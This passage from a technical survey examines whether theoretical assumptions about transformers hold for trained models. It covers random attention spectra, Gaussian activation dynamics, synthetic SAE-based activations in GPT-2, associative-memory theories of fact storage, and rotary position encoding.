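The coefficients come from approximating an exponential by a straight line. The scores S are close to standard Gaussian, so e^(βS) divided by its average has variance e^(β²) − 1. The best-fitting line has slope β and accounts for β² of that variance, or 58% of it at β = 1 and only 7% at β = 2. The curved remainder has the same effect on the spectrum as independent noise.

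The replacement preserves the spectrum of the layer's output (the distribution of its squared singular values) once the part that comes from averaging all tokens equally is removed. The spectrum shows how many directions the output uses and how strongly, but not which directions they are. The individual weights differ between the two versions.

In this theorem, the query and key weights are random Gaussians. The value and output weights, which determine what each token sends and how the heads combine, can take almost any values of bounded size that are independent of the queries. The input tokens are fixed and exactly orthogonal, and the context length grows in proportion to the widths. Given the keys, orthogonal inputs make the scores from different tokens independent, so the proof can replace whole rows of the attention matrix with Gaussian rows of the same covariance.

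Hayase and Karakida compared the two spectra at the dimensions of seven public models, including BERT-base and GPT-3. The average difference between matching eigenvalues was between 0.24% and 2.82% of their mean. They took only the dimensions from those models and used random weights and orthogonal inputs. The comparison therefore shows that the limit is accurate at realistic sizes, but it doesn't test whether the limit describes a trained model processing text.

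Real inputs violate the orthogonality assumption badly. If two activations have a cosine of 0.85, as is common in middle layers, random query weights produce queries with a correlation of 0.85, so their rows of attention scores are not independent. Hayase and Karakida leave the case of general inputs as an open problem. Attention is also very diffuse in their setting. At β = 1 with 2,048 tokens, a typical token's largest attention weight is only about 1%.

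The theorem is more useful for untrained networks, where the assumption of random weights is accurate. Hayase and Karakida used it to predict how well a linear readout can learn from frozen, randomly initialised attention. For example, sharing keys and values between heads reduces the number of parameters without changing the limiting spectrum.

### Gaussians that stay Gaussian

If activations stayed Gaussian from layer to layer, a researcher could track their distribution through the network using only a mean and a covariance. Alcalde, Ji and Zuazua (2026), in *Reachability and Asymptotics of Gaussian Transformer Dynamics*, prove that they do in a simplified transformer. They treat the tokens as a continuous distribution and the layers as continuous time, leave out normalisation, and make the feed-forward block affine (a matrix multiplication plus a constant).

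Suppose the tokens follow a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ. A token at x gives a token at y a weight proportional to e^(yᵀBx), where B combines the query and key weights. Multiplying a Gaussian density by this exponential gives another Gaussian with the same covariance and a mean of μ + ΣBx. The attention output is therefore

V(μ + ΣBx),

where V holds the value weights. This is an affine function of x, and an affine map turns a Gaussian into another Gaussian. The distribution therefore stays Gaussian for as long as the solution exists.

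With two clusters, the argument fails because the balance between them depends on x. In one dimension, suppose that half the tokens are at +1 and half at −1, with V = 1. The attention output at x is

(e^(Bx) − e^(−Bx))/(e^(Bx) + e^(−Bx)) = tanh(Bx),

which is not affine. The matched Gaussian has mean 0 and variance 1, so it predicts an output of Bx. With B = 3, the token at +1 has a true output of 0.995 and a predicted output of 3. The prediction is impossible for the real tokens, because attention averages their values and no value is larger than 1.

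The result also fails with a nonlinear feed-forward block. For ReLU, Alcalde and colleagues bound how fast the distribution departs from the Gaussian solution, but only for short times and when the initial covariance is small enough.

In two pretrained models, the text encoder ModernBERT (22 layers) and the small image model Tiny-DeiT (12 layers), the distance between each layer's activations and a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance stayed comparatively small through the early and middle layers, then rose sharply in the deeper ones. In ModernBERT, the distribution of a typical coordinate became wider and flatter with depth, while in Tiny-DeiT it stayed closer to a bell curve.

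The inputs in this experiment were 8,192 independent Gaussian vectors per batch, not text or images. The result therefore shows that it takes several layers of trained weights to make Gaussian inputs clearly non-Gaussian, but not that real inputs are ever close to Gaussian. One of the two distance measures can also miss non-Gaussian structure, because it compares the distributions along random directions. Each direction mixes hundreds of coordinates, so by the central limit theorem even clustered or sparse data can look Gaussian along it.

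The reduced theory still gives useful qualitative predictions. In one dimension, without the feed-forward block, the variance s changes at the rate 2VBs², so it becomes infinite in finite time if V and B have the same sign and shrinks if they have opposite signs. Alcalde and colleagues found the same division in modified Tiny-DeiT blocks that kept their nonlinear feed-forward parts. Total variance grew rapidly when V and B were both positive and stayed bounded when they had opposite signs. However, these blocks lacked normalisation, which would limit the growth in an ordinary transformer.

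### Two summaries of a layer

Oskin tested the Gaussian assumption on text, using an identity called Stein's lemma. If x is a standard Gaussian number and g is a smooth function that doesn't grow too fast, then

E[x g(x)] = E[g′(x)],

where E denotes an average. The proof is an integration by parts. The Gaussian density φ satisfies φ′(x) = −xφ(x), so the integral of x·g(x)·φ(x) equals the integral of −g(x)·φ′(x), which equals the integral of g′(x)·φ(x).

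The left side is the slope of the best straight line through g, and the right side is the average of g's local slopes. The two are equal for Gaussian inputs but can differ for others. For g(x) = x³, both are 3 in the Gaussian case. If x is instead +1 or −1 with equal probability, the best line has slope 1, while the average local slope is still 3. The slope β in the attention theorem comes from the same identity.

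For a transformer layer, both summaries are matrices. Let h be the activation that enters the layer and w the vector the layer adds to it. One matrix gives the best linear prediction of w from h, and the other, the mean Jacobian, averages how w responds to small changes in h. For Gaussian activations, the two matrices are equal by Stein's lemma.

Oskin computed both matrices in his GPT-2-sized models. The cosine between them was 0.44 on real activations and 0.98 on synthetic activations with the same mean and covariance. Because the synthetic value is so high, estimation error is unlikely to explain the gap.

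This test is more informative than checking whether activations are Gaussian, because almost any large sample of real data would fail that check. In a linear layer, the two matrices would agree for any input distribution. They can differ only if the layer is nonlinear and the activations are non-Gaussian in a way that affects the layer's output.

Oskin also compared the best linear predictions on real and synthetic activations, looking at the antisymmetric part, which turns vectors instead of stretching them. On synthetic activations, this part was 0.82 times as large as on real ones, and its direction differed by about 65°. A simulation with matched Gaussians would therefore get the amount of turning roughly right but its direction mostly wrong.

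These measurements don't show which property of real activations is responsible. Massive activations are one candidate, because a Gaussian can't confine large values to a few tokens. In the earlier example, one token in 30 had 40 times the usual length. A matched Gaussian would spread that variance over all tokens, giving a typical token a component of about 7 along the long token's direction, whereas an ordinary real token has a total length of 1.

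Oskin trained these small models himself on one text collection, so the value of 0.44 may not carry over to larger ones.

### Activations built from autoencoder directions

If a matched Gaussian is too simple, the next step is to build synthetic activations from the directions of a trained sparse autoencoder. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) tested whether GPT-2 small responds to such activations as it does to real ones.

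They took the activation of the last token in a ten-token prompt, early in the network, and moved it in steps of length 0.5 towards a target. At each step, they measured how far the activation after the final layer had moved. It usually changed slowly at first and then jumped, and they recorded the step at which it rose most steeply. They repeated this 1,000 times with each of several kinds of target:

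- another real activation;
- a draw from a matched Gaussian;
- a sum of SAE directions, in which each direction active in the starting activation is replaced by another that is active about equally often, at the same strength;
- a similar sum in which the new directions also have roughly the same cosines with the strongest direction as in the real activation.

In the table, the KS distance is the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of steps for a target and the one for real targets, so 0 means the two are identical. The last column repeats the comparison using steps that each cover 1% of the way to the target instead of a fixed length.

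| Target | Mean step of steepest rise | KS distance, fixed steps | KS distance, percentage steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 41.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Matched Gaussian | 52.5 | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| SAE directions, similar frequency | 49.6 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| SAE directions, cosines also matched | 43.5 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

GPT-2's output changes sooner when an activation is moved toward a real activation than when it is moved toward a Gaussian sample with matched statistics. Distance doesn't explain this, since both kinds of target were about 40 units away on average.

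With fixed steps, adding the cosines closed most of the remaining gap between synthetic and real activations. Giglemiani and colleagues concluded that the relations between directions matter, and that real activations are not just an arbitrary collection of directions, or "bag of SAE latents".

The percentage steps weaken that conclusion. The procedure that matches cosines also chooses a strongest direction with a cosine of about 0.42 to the one in the starting activation, which brings the target closer. A closer target takes fewer fixed steps to reach. With percentage steps, the benefit of adding cosines shrinks to the difference between 0.27 and 0.22. Dropping the requirement on the strongest direction gives a better match, at 0.17, and so does choosing the SAE directions completely at random, at 0.19. (The paper's text ranks the random choice last in this comparison, but its table doesn't.)

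The difference between SAE directions and a matched Gaussian persists with both methods. Giglemiani and colleagues also used the SAE's reconstructions of real activations as targets, and the KS distances were only 0.02 with fixed steps and 0.11 with percentage steps. The autoencoder therefore keeps most of what affects the model's response, so the synthetic activations must differ from real ones mainly in which directions are active together and how strongly.

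A second experiment moved each kind of activation towards a matched Gaussian. When real activations were moved, GPT-2's final layer changed little at first, as Heimersheim and Mendel had found. This plateau was much less pronounced for all the synthetic activations. It was about as pronounced for those with matched cosines as for draws from the Gaussian, and weaker for those without matched cosines. The plateau may indicate error correction, and even the construction that did best in the first, fixed-step test failed to reproduce it.

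The real activations also gave direct evidence against the independence assumption. About 21 SAE directions were active at a time, and the average cosine between them was 0.29, compared with a typical size of 0.036 for random directions of this width. Because the average is positive, the overlaps do not cancel as random ones would. If 20 other features were active at equal strength with that average cosine, the interference would be 5.8 times the signal, while the random-vector estimate √(k/d) gives 0.16. The actual strengths are very unequal, with the strongest direction accounting for about half of the total, and an autoencoder may split one property into several neighbouring directions, so 5.8 is not an estimate of the interference inside GPT-2.

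Giglemiani and colleagues say that their synthetic activations did not closely match the real distribution of cosines, and they left co-occurrence for later work. Their experiments cover only the last token at one layer of one small model.

### What the mean and covariance determine

Synthetic activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones reproduce the average and variance of a reading and the correlation between two readings, because these depend only on the mean and covariance. They also reproduce the squared error of a linear readout if they preserve the readout's correlation with the quantity it predicts. The formula for the mean squared interference contains only averages of products of two feature strengths, so Gaussian strengths with the same second moments would give the same value.

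Synthetic activations with matched statistics would not give the right number of false readings, because the number of readings above a threshold depends on the whole distribution. Suppose a feature is active on 1% of tokens, always at strength 10, and its reading is free of interference. The reading then has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of almost exactly 1. The real reading exceeds a threshold of 5 on 1% of tokens, but a Gaussian with the same mean and standard deviation would exceed it on fewer than one token in two million.

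Covariance alone is also not enough to find features. A Gaussian with matched covariance looks the same in every direction after whitening, so no method can recover the original feature directions from it. A simulation meant to test sparse autoencoders therefore needs sparse features.

Whether matched Gaussians behave like real activations in a nonlinear layer depends on the layer and its inputs. Softmax averages exponentials of the scores, and this average depends on every moment of their distribution, but a nonlinear layer can be nearly linear if its inputs vary only slightly. Researchers can check by running the layer on both real and synthetic activations and comparing the quantity of interest. The two experiments on GPT-2 showed that agreement on one quantity may not extend to another.

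## Whether theories of fact storage hold for learned embeddings

A language model can complete "The capital of France is" without looking anything up, so its parameters must contain the answer. The standard theory treats a weight matrix as an associative memory, which stores pairs of vectors and returns one member of a pair when given the other. Most theorems about these memories assume random embeddings. But a trained model learns its embeddings from the same text that contains the facts, so related facts may have related vectors.

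### Retrieving one fact among many

Each fact links a key, such as the vector for "France", to a value, such as the vector for "Paris". (These keys are not the key vectors of attention.) To store N facts, the memory multiplies each value v_i by its transposed key u_i and adds up the resulting matrices, which are called outer products:

W = Σ v_i u_iᵀ.

If all the vectors have length 1, multiplying W by one of the keys gives

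W u_i = v_i + Σ (u_j · u_i) v_j, with the sum over all j other than i.

The first term is the signal. The sum is the crosstalk, which contains every other stored value, weighted by how much its key overlaps with the key in use. Perpendicular keys produce no crosstalk, and nearly perpendicular ones produce little.

The model chooses the answer whose vector has the largest dot product with this output. For the correct answer, the signal contributes 1 and every other fact contributes (u_j · u_i)(v_j · v_i). If keys and values are random and independent, each overlap has variance 1/d, so the product has variance 1/d², and

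standard deviation of the crosstalk ≈ √N/d.

At d = 4,096, 100,000 facts produce crosstalk of only 0.077. If each fact contributed a single overlap instead of a product of two, the crosstalk would be 4.9.

Wrong answers score near zero, with similar noise. To retrieve all N facts, the correct answers must outscore the wrong ones in about N² comparisons, each with a noise variance of about 2N/d². The same bell-curve estimate as for random directions then gives N ≈ d²/(8 ln N), or about 170,000 facts at d = 4,096.

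This simple memory fails badly if the keys share a common direction. Suppose any two keys have a cosine of 0.85, as activations often do in middle layers, and the values are still random. Every query then also retrieves all the other facts at 85% strength. The correct answer scores only 0.15 higher than each stored wrong answer on average, and with 100 facts the noise in that difference has a standard deviation of 0.19. Subtracting the average key from every key before building W removes the problem.

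### Training with frozen random embeddings

In *Birth of a Transformer*, Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023) used associative memories to study how a transformer learns to combine general knowledge with information in its prompt. They generated sequences of characters that mostly followed the letter-pair statistics of Shakespeare. In each sequence, however, each of a few trigger characters was always followed by the same character, which changed from one sequence to the next. After seeing a trigger once, a two-layer transformer predicted the character that followed it with over 99% accuracy if the triggers were the same in every sequence, and 95% if they varied. A one-layer transformer reached about 55%.

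To analyse training, Bietti and colleagues froze the input, output and positional embeddings at their random starting values, along with some of the attention matrices. They proved that gradient descent on a matrix between fixed embeddings produces the starting matrix plus a weighted sum of outer products, however the embeddings are arranged. Near-orthogonality matters only for the next step, which equates the weight of each pair with the memory's score for that pair.

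Their formula for the gradient also suggests that training can cope with a direction shared by all the keys. Suppose that N facts are equally common, each has its own answer, and W starts at zero, so that the model gives every answer a probability of 1/N. The first update is then proportional to

Σ (v_i − v̄) u_iᵀ,

where v̄ is the average value. The differences v_i − v̄ add up to zero, so any component that all the keys have in common cancels. A model with a large average cosine between keys can therefore still learn a working memory, although the cancellation is incomplete if some facts are much more common than others.

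Researchers in this field commonly assume that embeddings are random or nearly orthogonal. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) call the associative view "a convenient and highly effective abstraction" and cite nine works that use it. However, their own results are evidence against it as a description of what models learn.

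### Why overlapping embeddings store more facts

Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) proved a version of the estimate above in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*. They assume that keys and values are independent random vectors on the unit sphere, and that no two keys have the same answer. With high probability, the sum of outer products W retrieves all N facts correctly if d² is larger than N times some power of log N. Since W has d² entries, the number of facts it can store grows almost in proportion to the number of parameters.

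Strictly orthogonal keys limit the memory to d facts, so at d = 4,096 it can store only 4,096 facts instead of about 170,000. Letting keys overlap allows many more of them. This makes each retrieval noisier, but retrieval is still correct as long as the right answer has the highest score. Classical associative memories had to reproduce the stored vector itself, which limited them to about d facts.

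The condition that no two keys share an answer affects how many facts the memory can store. If every answer is "yes" or "no", only the difference between the two scores matters, so the memory reduces to a single vector of d numbers that has to separate the "yes" keys from the "no" keys. Such a vector can fit arbitrary answers for only about d keys.

Nichani and colleagues remove this restriction with a two-layer network, or MLP (multi-layer perceptron), the usual feed-forward block in a transformer. Their construction begins with a layer of random weights and produces approximately

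Σ (u_j · u_i)^k v_j, with the sum over all j,

for some power k. The signal stays at 1, but the crosstalk shrinks, since a typical overlap of 1/64 becomes 1/4,096 when squared. With m hidden neurons, the number of facts grows in proportion to md, ignoring logarithmic factors. A wider MLP can therefore store more facts without wider embeddings.

Most facts depend on both a subject and a relation, such as "France" and "capital". Bietti and colleagues point out that a linear memory given the sum of two vectors returns the sum of two separate lookups. Two lookups can be enough if different relations have different sets of answers, as Nichani and colleagues assume. "France" raises the score of everything stored about France, "capital" raises the score of every capital, and only "Paris" gets both increases. They prove that a one-layer transformer can answer every such question if the number of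 attention parameters or the number of MLP parameters grows roughly in proportion to the number of facts.

Nichani and colleagues justify fixed embeddings by noting that the whole network uses them, so they can't be tailored to a single memory's task. This is a good reason to treat the embeddings as given, but not as random.

### Whether gradient descent finds the memory

Proving that suitable weights exist doesn't show that training will find them. *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings* (Vural, Bietti and colleagues, 2026) studies training with fixed Gaussian embeddings and a finite number of examples. Each example is a sequence of L random tokens from a vocabulary of size V. An extra vector marks one token, and the model has to find that token and return the answer paired with it. Training consists of one small gradient step followed by two large ones.

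For short sequences, the model can learn all V pairs with the smallest possible width, about √V, and roughly V examples, few more than it needs to see every token once. Longer sequences add noise to the gradient, and overlap between embeddings increases that noise. According to the paper's formula for the model without an MLP, ignoring logarithmic factors, the model needs more examples or wider embeddings once the sequence length L exceeds about V^(5/8). Beyond that length, doubling L requires four times as many examples or embeddings about 2.5 times as wide.

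The overlap that increases capacity also makes the memory harder to learn. Vural and colleagues prove that part of this trade-off affects any method that learns only from gradients of the untrained transformer, and they observed similar scaling when they trained the model to a low loss. Their embeddings overlap but are still random, so these results do not show what happens with learned embeddings.

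### Stretching the embeddings

Some kinds of anisotropy cannot invalidate the capacity theorem. Suppose that an invertible matrix A stretches the key vectors, so that each key becomes Au_i. The memory WA⁻¹ then returns exactly what W returned before, because

(WA⁻¹)(Au_i) = Wu_i.

A similar change to W compensates for stretched values. The theorem only guarantees that a suitable W exists, so it holds for any invertible stretching of random embeddings, however uneven. Another matrix will work even where the simple sum of outer products may not. The first and last layers of an MLP can absorb the same changes, although extreme stretching may require more numerical precision than a real network has.

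Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of distortion in *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*. They drew random embeddings and rescaled the embedding matrix's singular values to set the ratio of the largest to the smallest. They then searched for the smallest MLP that could store a random one-to-one set of facts without error.

The construction by Nichani and colleagues stopped storing facts perfectly once the ratio passed a moderate threshold. Whitening the embeddings and building the inverse transformation into the MLP's weights made it work again. MLPs trained by gradient descent worked without whitening, and their size still scaled the same way with the number of facts, but they needed more parameters as the answers became harder to tell apart. Whitening also allowed trained MLPs to be smaller, so ordinary training had not fully compensated for the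 stretching.

Dugan and colleagues used a quantity they call decodability to measure how hard the answers are to tell apart. For each value vector, they found the output that best separates it from all the others, and decodability is the smallest of these separations. It explained more than 97% of the variation in the size an MLP needed. The largest cosine between any two value vectors, which is the quantity that incoherence bounds, explained only 10% for trained MLPs and 44% for constructed ones.

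A model can distinguish two vectors even when their cosine is 1. If they point the same way but one is twice as long, an output in their common direction selects the longer one, and an output in the opposite direction selects the shorter one. So although small cosines are enough for good decodability between vectors of equal length, they aren't necessary.

Inside a transformer, attention delivers a slightly wrong key to the MLP, and whitening can amplify the error. If the embeddings vary a tenth as much along one axis as along the others, whitening multiplies any error along that axis by ten relative to errors along the others. In one-layer transformers, Dugan and colleagues found that more strongly whitened MLPs stored more facts, but that the transformer could retrieve a smaller share of them. Stretching therefore matters more for noisy retrieval than for storage.

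### A scaling law with penalties

Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, a study that shares several researchers with the previous one, derived how the geometry of the embeddings enters the capacity. Each hidden neuron in their construction multiplies two random projections of the input, which approximates the case k = 2 above. For random keys and values, the smallest lead of a correct answer over a wrong one is at least

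1 − C √(N log N/(md)),

where C is a constant. The lead is positive if the number of parameters, which is proportional to md, grows as N log N.

No arrangement of embeddings can improve on this growth for arbitrary facts. If each parameter has b bits, P parameters have at most 2^(bP) possible settings. N keys with M possible answers each allow M^N different sets of facts. Storing any one of these sets on demand therefore takes at least

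P ≥ N log₂ M/b

parameters, which is again of order N log N if there are as many answers as keys. Learned embeddings can change the constant, but they can't reduce the growth rate.

Learned embeddings can also make crosstalk worse, however. For arbitrary embeddings, Garcia and colleagues multiply the crosstalk by three penalties, one for crowded keys, one for crowded values and one for alignment between the two kinds of crowding. The required number of parameters grows with the square of the penalties' product, so doubling the product takes four times as many parameters. If the penalties stay constant as the number of facts N grows, the required number of parameters still scales as N log N, but with a larger constant. The penalties could also grow with N, for example if a larger set of entities contains more near-duplicates.

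To test uneven embeddings, Garcia and colleagues multiplied the component of every key and value along one direction by 2.5, then scaled the vectors back to length 1. All the methods lost capacity, including trained MLPs. The construction by Nichani and colleagues and the unwhitened version of the new construction no longer followed the N log N law. Whitening helped more than it had with evenly spread embeddings. The best construction, which also fits its first-layer weights to the embeddings, still followed the law and needed 4–8 times as many parameters as a trained MLP. Garcia and colleagues say this gap is the same as for evenly spread embeddings, but elsewhere they give 6–10 times for that case.

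This distortion is mild compared with the distortion in real activations. It reduces the effective dimension only to about 107 out of 128, whereas Oskin measured about 10 out of 768 in the middle of his models. It also leaves the average vector near zero. The test shows that a small departure from evenness is enough to break some constructions, but it doesn't show how much a realistic departure would reduce capacity.

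In a second test, Garcia and colleagues used real activations, recording the inputs and outputs of the MLP in layer 14 of Qwen3-0.6B for 500,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. They treated each input as a key and its own output as the value, then searched for the narrowest whitened construction that recalled 98% of the pairs. As the number of pairs, N, rose from 512 to 16,384, the number of parameters again followed N log N. Log N grows by a factor of only about 1.6 over this range, so an extra logarithmic factor could easily have gone unnoticed, but much faster growth would have been visible.

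This is the best evidence that the scaling law applies to learned vectors. It covers only the whitened construction on one layer of a small model, so it doesn't show how much lower capacity is with these activations than with random vectors, or how much better a trained MLP would do.

The paper's title refers to a further theorem, that every MLP of this type is equivalent to an associative memory. ("Hebbian" is another name for storage by outer products.) An MLP's output is a linear function of its hidden neurons. If their activities are linearly independent across the stored examples, a least-squares fit of the outputs to the activities recovers the output weights exactly. Whitening the hidden activities and adding up outer products performs this fit. The theorem therefore applies even to an MLP that has learned no facts, and doesn't show whether its embeddings behave like random ones.

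### Related keys with related answers

The alignment penalty covers the case in which similar keys have similar values. For example, the keys France and Germany probably have similar embeddings, and so do the values Paris and Berlin. Random embeddings rule out this case, and so does pairing keys and values at random, as in most of the tests above. The Qwen3 test instead kept each input with its own output.

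The simple linear memory shows what such a relationship does. Let the two keys have a cosine of a and the two values a cosine of b. When the memory receives "France", the fact about France gives Paris a lead of 1 − b over Berlin. The fact about Germany, retrieved at strength a, reduces the lead by a(1 − b). What remains is

(1 − a)(1 − b).

With a = b = 0.5, the lead is 0.25 instead of 1. If the noise comes from 100,000 unrelated facts at d = 4,096, the lead falls from about 9 standard deviations to about 3.

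The relationship helps against an unrelated answer such as "oxygen". Ten other countries with the same cosines would each add 0.5 × 0.5 to the score of Paris, raising its lead from 1 to 3.5. Learned embeddings should therefore make this memory better than random ones would at finding the right category, but worse at choosing within it. A capacity theorem that requires every answer to be correct reflects only the second effect.

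### Facts stored in the embeddings themselves

In all these theories, the embeddings are given and the weights between them hold the facts. But for 170,000 entities at d = 4,096, the embedding table has about 700 million entries, while W has 17 million. If training can change the embeddings, it may store facts in them instead.

Noroozizadeh and colleagues found that it does. They had transformers memorise a graph in which many separate paths of equal length start from one root. In some training examples, the model received a node and had to output a neighbour, so that it learned every connection in both directions. In others, it received the last node of a path and had to output the whole route from the root. The researchers trained on the routes to some of the end nodes and tested on the rest, which the model had seen only as separate connections.

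Only the first step of a route is difficult, because the root has many neighbours and nothing about any one of them shows whether it leads to the requested end node. After that step, each node has only one neighbour further from the root. With an associative memory, the model would have to find the first step by following the path backwards from its end, one lookup for each connection. The training examples don't show the intermediate lookups, so Noroozizadeh and colleagues argue that the time needed to learn this procedure should grow exponentially with path length. Yet the models learned the task even on very large graphs. Mamba, a different type of sequence model, also learned it.

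The proposed explanation is geometric memory. An associative memory scores a connection between nodes i and j as u_jᵀWu_i, with arbitrary embeddings. In the simplest geometric memory, the score is just u_i · u_j, and the embeddings reflect each node's place in the whole graph. Nodes on the same path have similar embeddings even if they never appeared together in training. The model can then find the first step by choosing the root's neighbour whose embedding is most similar to the end node's.

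The mathematics is similar to that for the months and the WordNet hierarchy. Let A now be the matrix with a 1 for each pair of connected nodes and a 0 for every other pair. Each entry of A^ℓ counts the ℓ-step routes between two nodes. Raising A to a power raises its eigenvalues to the same power, so the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues dominate A^ℓ when ℓ is large. Embeddings built from these few eigenvectors therefore contain information about distant connections, even though the training data list only direct ones.

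Noroozizadeh and colleagues argue that the usual explanations don't account for this arrangement. It appears even when the model trains only on individual connections, so the route-finding task isn't necessary. It also appears when no limit on the embeddings' rank forces the model to compress the graph, and when the geometric solution is harder to find than a lookup table and takes just as many numbers to describe. In a simple two-layer model, they trace the geometry to the fact that training with the standard prediction loss tends to favour the leading eigenvectors. They leave open why it happens in deep models.

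The evidence comes from artificial graphs, and embeddings were more strongly geometric in the simple two-layer models than in the transformers. Real transformers may well combine the two kinds of memory. An isolated fact, such as an arbitrary telephone number, has less global structure for a model to use than a graph does.

For graphs like these, though, the results contradict the claim that embeddings are arbitrary labels and that the weights between them hold all the facts. The results are consistent with Nichani and colleagues' theorem, which states how much a memory with random embeddings can store, whether or not training produces one. The counting bound also still holds, provided that P includes the embeddings whenever they change with the facts. Noroozizadeh and colleagues suggest that studying capacity from a geometric perspective could give very different answers. That is plausible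 for facts with a common structure, because the bound applies to arbitrary sets of facts and a particular set may need far fewer parameters. The capacity experiments described here can't settle the question, because they all kept the embeddings fixed, so geometric memory couldn't develop.

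## Whether theories of attention hold for real queries, keys and text

Theories of attention also replace learned vectors with simpler ones. With rotary position encoding, the most common way to give a transformer the order of its tokens, attention scores fall with distance for some queries and keys, rise for others, and show no trend for random ones, so the result depends on which vectors a theory assumes. This is less of a problem for signal propagation theory, which tracks the size and similarity of activations from layer to layer, because it mainly describes untrained networks, whose weights really are random.

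### How rotary encoding uses position

Rotary position encoding (RoPE) works inside each attention head, one of several sets of query, key and value weights that a layer applies in parallel. It splits the d coordinates of a head's queries and keys into d/2 pairs and treats each pair as an arrow in a plane. For a token at position p, it rotates arrow i by the angle pθ_i, where

θ_i = B^(−2i/d), for i = 0, 1, …, d/2 − 1.

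B is a constant called the base, often 10,000. With a base of 10,000, the fastest arrow turns by 1 radian per token and the slowest by about 1/10,000 of a radian.

Rotating a query arrow and a key arrow by the same angle leaves their dot product unchanged, so only the distance between the two tokens matters. Let Δ be that distance, q_i and k_i the arrows in pair i, and φ_i the angle between them before rotation. The score is

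Σ ‖q_i‖ ‖k_i‖ cos(Δθ_i + φ_i), with the sum over all pairs.

### The original argument for decay

Su and colleagues, who introduced RoPE, argued that scores decay as tokens move apart, which would make a model favour nearby words. They illustrated this with a query and a key in which every coordinate is 1. Each φ_i is then zero, so pair i contributes 2cos(Δθ_i). The score starts at d and falls as the pairs rotate out of alignment, starting with the fastest. With d = 128 and a base of 10,000, the score averages about 70% of its starting value around a distance of 10, 43% around 100 and 18% around 1,000.

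The all-ones score can only fall from its value at distance zero, where every pair is aligned. If every coordinate of the key is −1 instead, each pair contributes −2cos(Δθ_i), and the score rises from −128 towards zero. In *Round and Round We Go! What Makes Rotary Positional Encodings Useful?*, Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) object that the argument leaves out queries and keys that start out misaligned, whose scores can increase with distance.

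Su and colleagues also gave an upper bound for arbitrary queries and keys. Li and Zhang (2025), in *ID-Align*, reproduce the proof. Let h_i be an arrow of length ‖q_i‖‖k_i‖ at angle φ_i, with a final h of zero, and let S_j be the sum of the first j arrows of length 1 at angles Δθ_i. Rearranging the sum gives

|score| ≤ (largest difference between neighbouring h_i) × Σ ‖S_j‖.

The lengths of the S_j tend to shrink with distance, so the bound does too. But a falling bound doesn't imply a falling score, and Li and Zhang note that this bound isn't tight. For the all-ones vectors with d = 128, the bound is 4,160 at distance zero, where the true score is 128. Even at distances so great that all 64 angles are effectively random, the bound is about 600, so it never shows that the score has dropped below 128.

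### Random queries and keys

Barbero and colleagues proved that if the query and key are independent standard Gaussian vectors, the expected score is zero at every distance. The score's whole distribution is also the same at every distance, because rotating a standard Gaussian vector doesn't change its distribution. The score has mean 0 and standard deviation √d whether the two vectors are at the same position or 5,000 tokens apart. In Barbero and colleagues' simulation, scores decayed with distance when the queries and keys were all-ones vectors, but not when they were Gaussian.

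This refutes the claim that RoPE makes attention scores decay with distance regardless of the query and key vectors. It doesn't show that scores stay constant with distance in a trained model, because training determines the queries and keys.

Another of their results makes no assumption about how the vectors are distributed. For any query and any distance, there is a key whose score is highest at exactly that distance. This key is a copy of the query with each pair of coordinates rotated backwards by the angle that RoPE will add at that distance, so all the pairs line up only there. Gemma 7B, an open model from Google, seems to use this mechanism. Barbero and colleagues found a head in its first layer that attends to the previous token and one in its last layer that attends to the current token, and both types of head rely mostly on the fastest-rotating pairs.

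In most of Gemma, however, the average length of queries and keys was greatest in the coordinate pairs that RoPE rotates most slowly. In standard Gaussian vectors, every pair has the same average length. The value vectors, which RoPE doesn't rotate, showed no such pattern, so RoPE is the likely cause. These averages come from only ten short quotations from Shakespeare, but the paper reports consistent results for Llama 3.1 8B.

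### When the averages are not zero

Suppose that the query and key are still independent but have averages μ_q and μ_k. Write R_Δ for the matrix that performs all the rotations at distance Δ. Averaging the score qᵀR_Δk over queries, with the key fixed, gives μ_qᵀR_Δk. Averaging that over keys gives

expected score = μ_qᵀ R_Δ μ_k.

Li and Zhang state this for Gaussian vectors, but the derivation uses only independence. If the average query or the average key is zero, the expected score is zero at every distance. Otherwise, the expected score is the same sum of cosines as before, with the two averages in place of q and k, and it can rise or fall with distance.

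If every query and key coordinate has an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, with d = 128, the expected score starts at 32 and follows the all-ones curve downwards. Individual scores vary around it with a standard deviation of about 14. If the key's coordinates average −0.5 instead, the expected score rises from −32 towards zero. Li and Zhang found both falling and rising trends in simulations with different averages.

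The previous-token head also fits this formula. In the idealised version that Barbero and colleagues describe, all keys are identical and every query is the same rotated copy of that key, so μ_qᵀR_Δμ_k peaks at a distance of one.

Queries and keys may also depend on each other. Let C be the matrix of covariances between the key's coordinates and the query's. The expected score is then

μ_qᵀ R_Δ μ_k + tr(R_Δ C),

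where tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length*, studied a case in which the second term matters. Their query has independent coordinates with variance σ², and the key of a "similar" token is the query plus noise. C is then σ² times the identity matrix, and the similar key's expected lead over a random key is

2σ² Σ cos(Δθ_i).

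This decays with distance even if all the averages are zero. The result that Gaussian scores have no trend concerns unrelated queries and keys, so the decay doesn't contradict it.

Men and colleagues argue that a model can retrieve information reliably only while this sum stays positive, so a longer context requires a larger base. By their calculation, a context of 8,000 tokens requires a base of about 84,000, and one of 32,000 tokens requires about 640,000. When they fine-tuned Llama2-7B on 32,000-token texts with various bases, its accuracy at finding a specific sentence dropped sharply for bases below the predicted minimum. Perplexity, the usual measure of how badly a model predicts text, hardly changed.

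The prediction was less accurate for a 2-billion-parameter model that Men and colleagues trained from scratch with a base of 100. That model could retrieve information from about the last 500 tokens, although the sum turns negative at a distance of about 60. They acknowledge that their limit isn't strict, because several layers together can pass information further than one layer can. Both experiments test the conclusion, not the assumption that coordinates are independent and equally variable. Gemma's heavier use of slow pairs contradicts that assumption.

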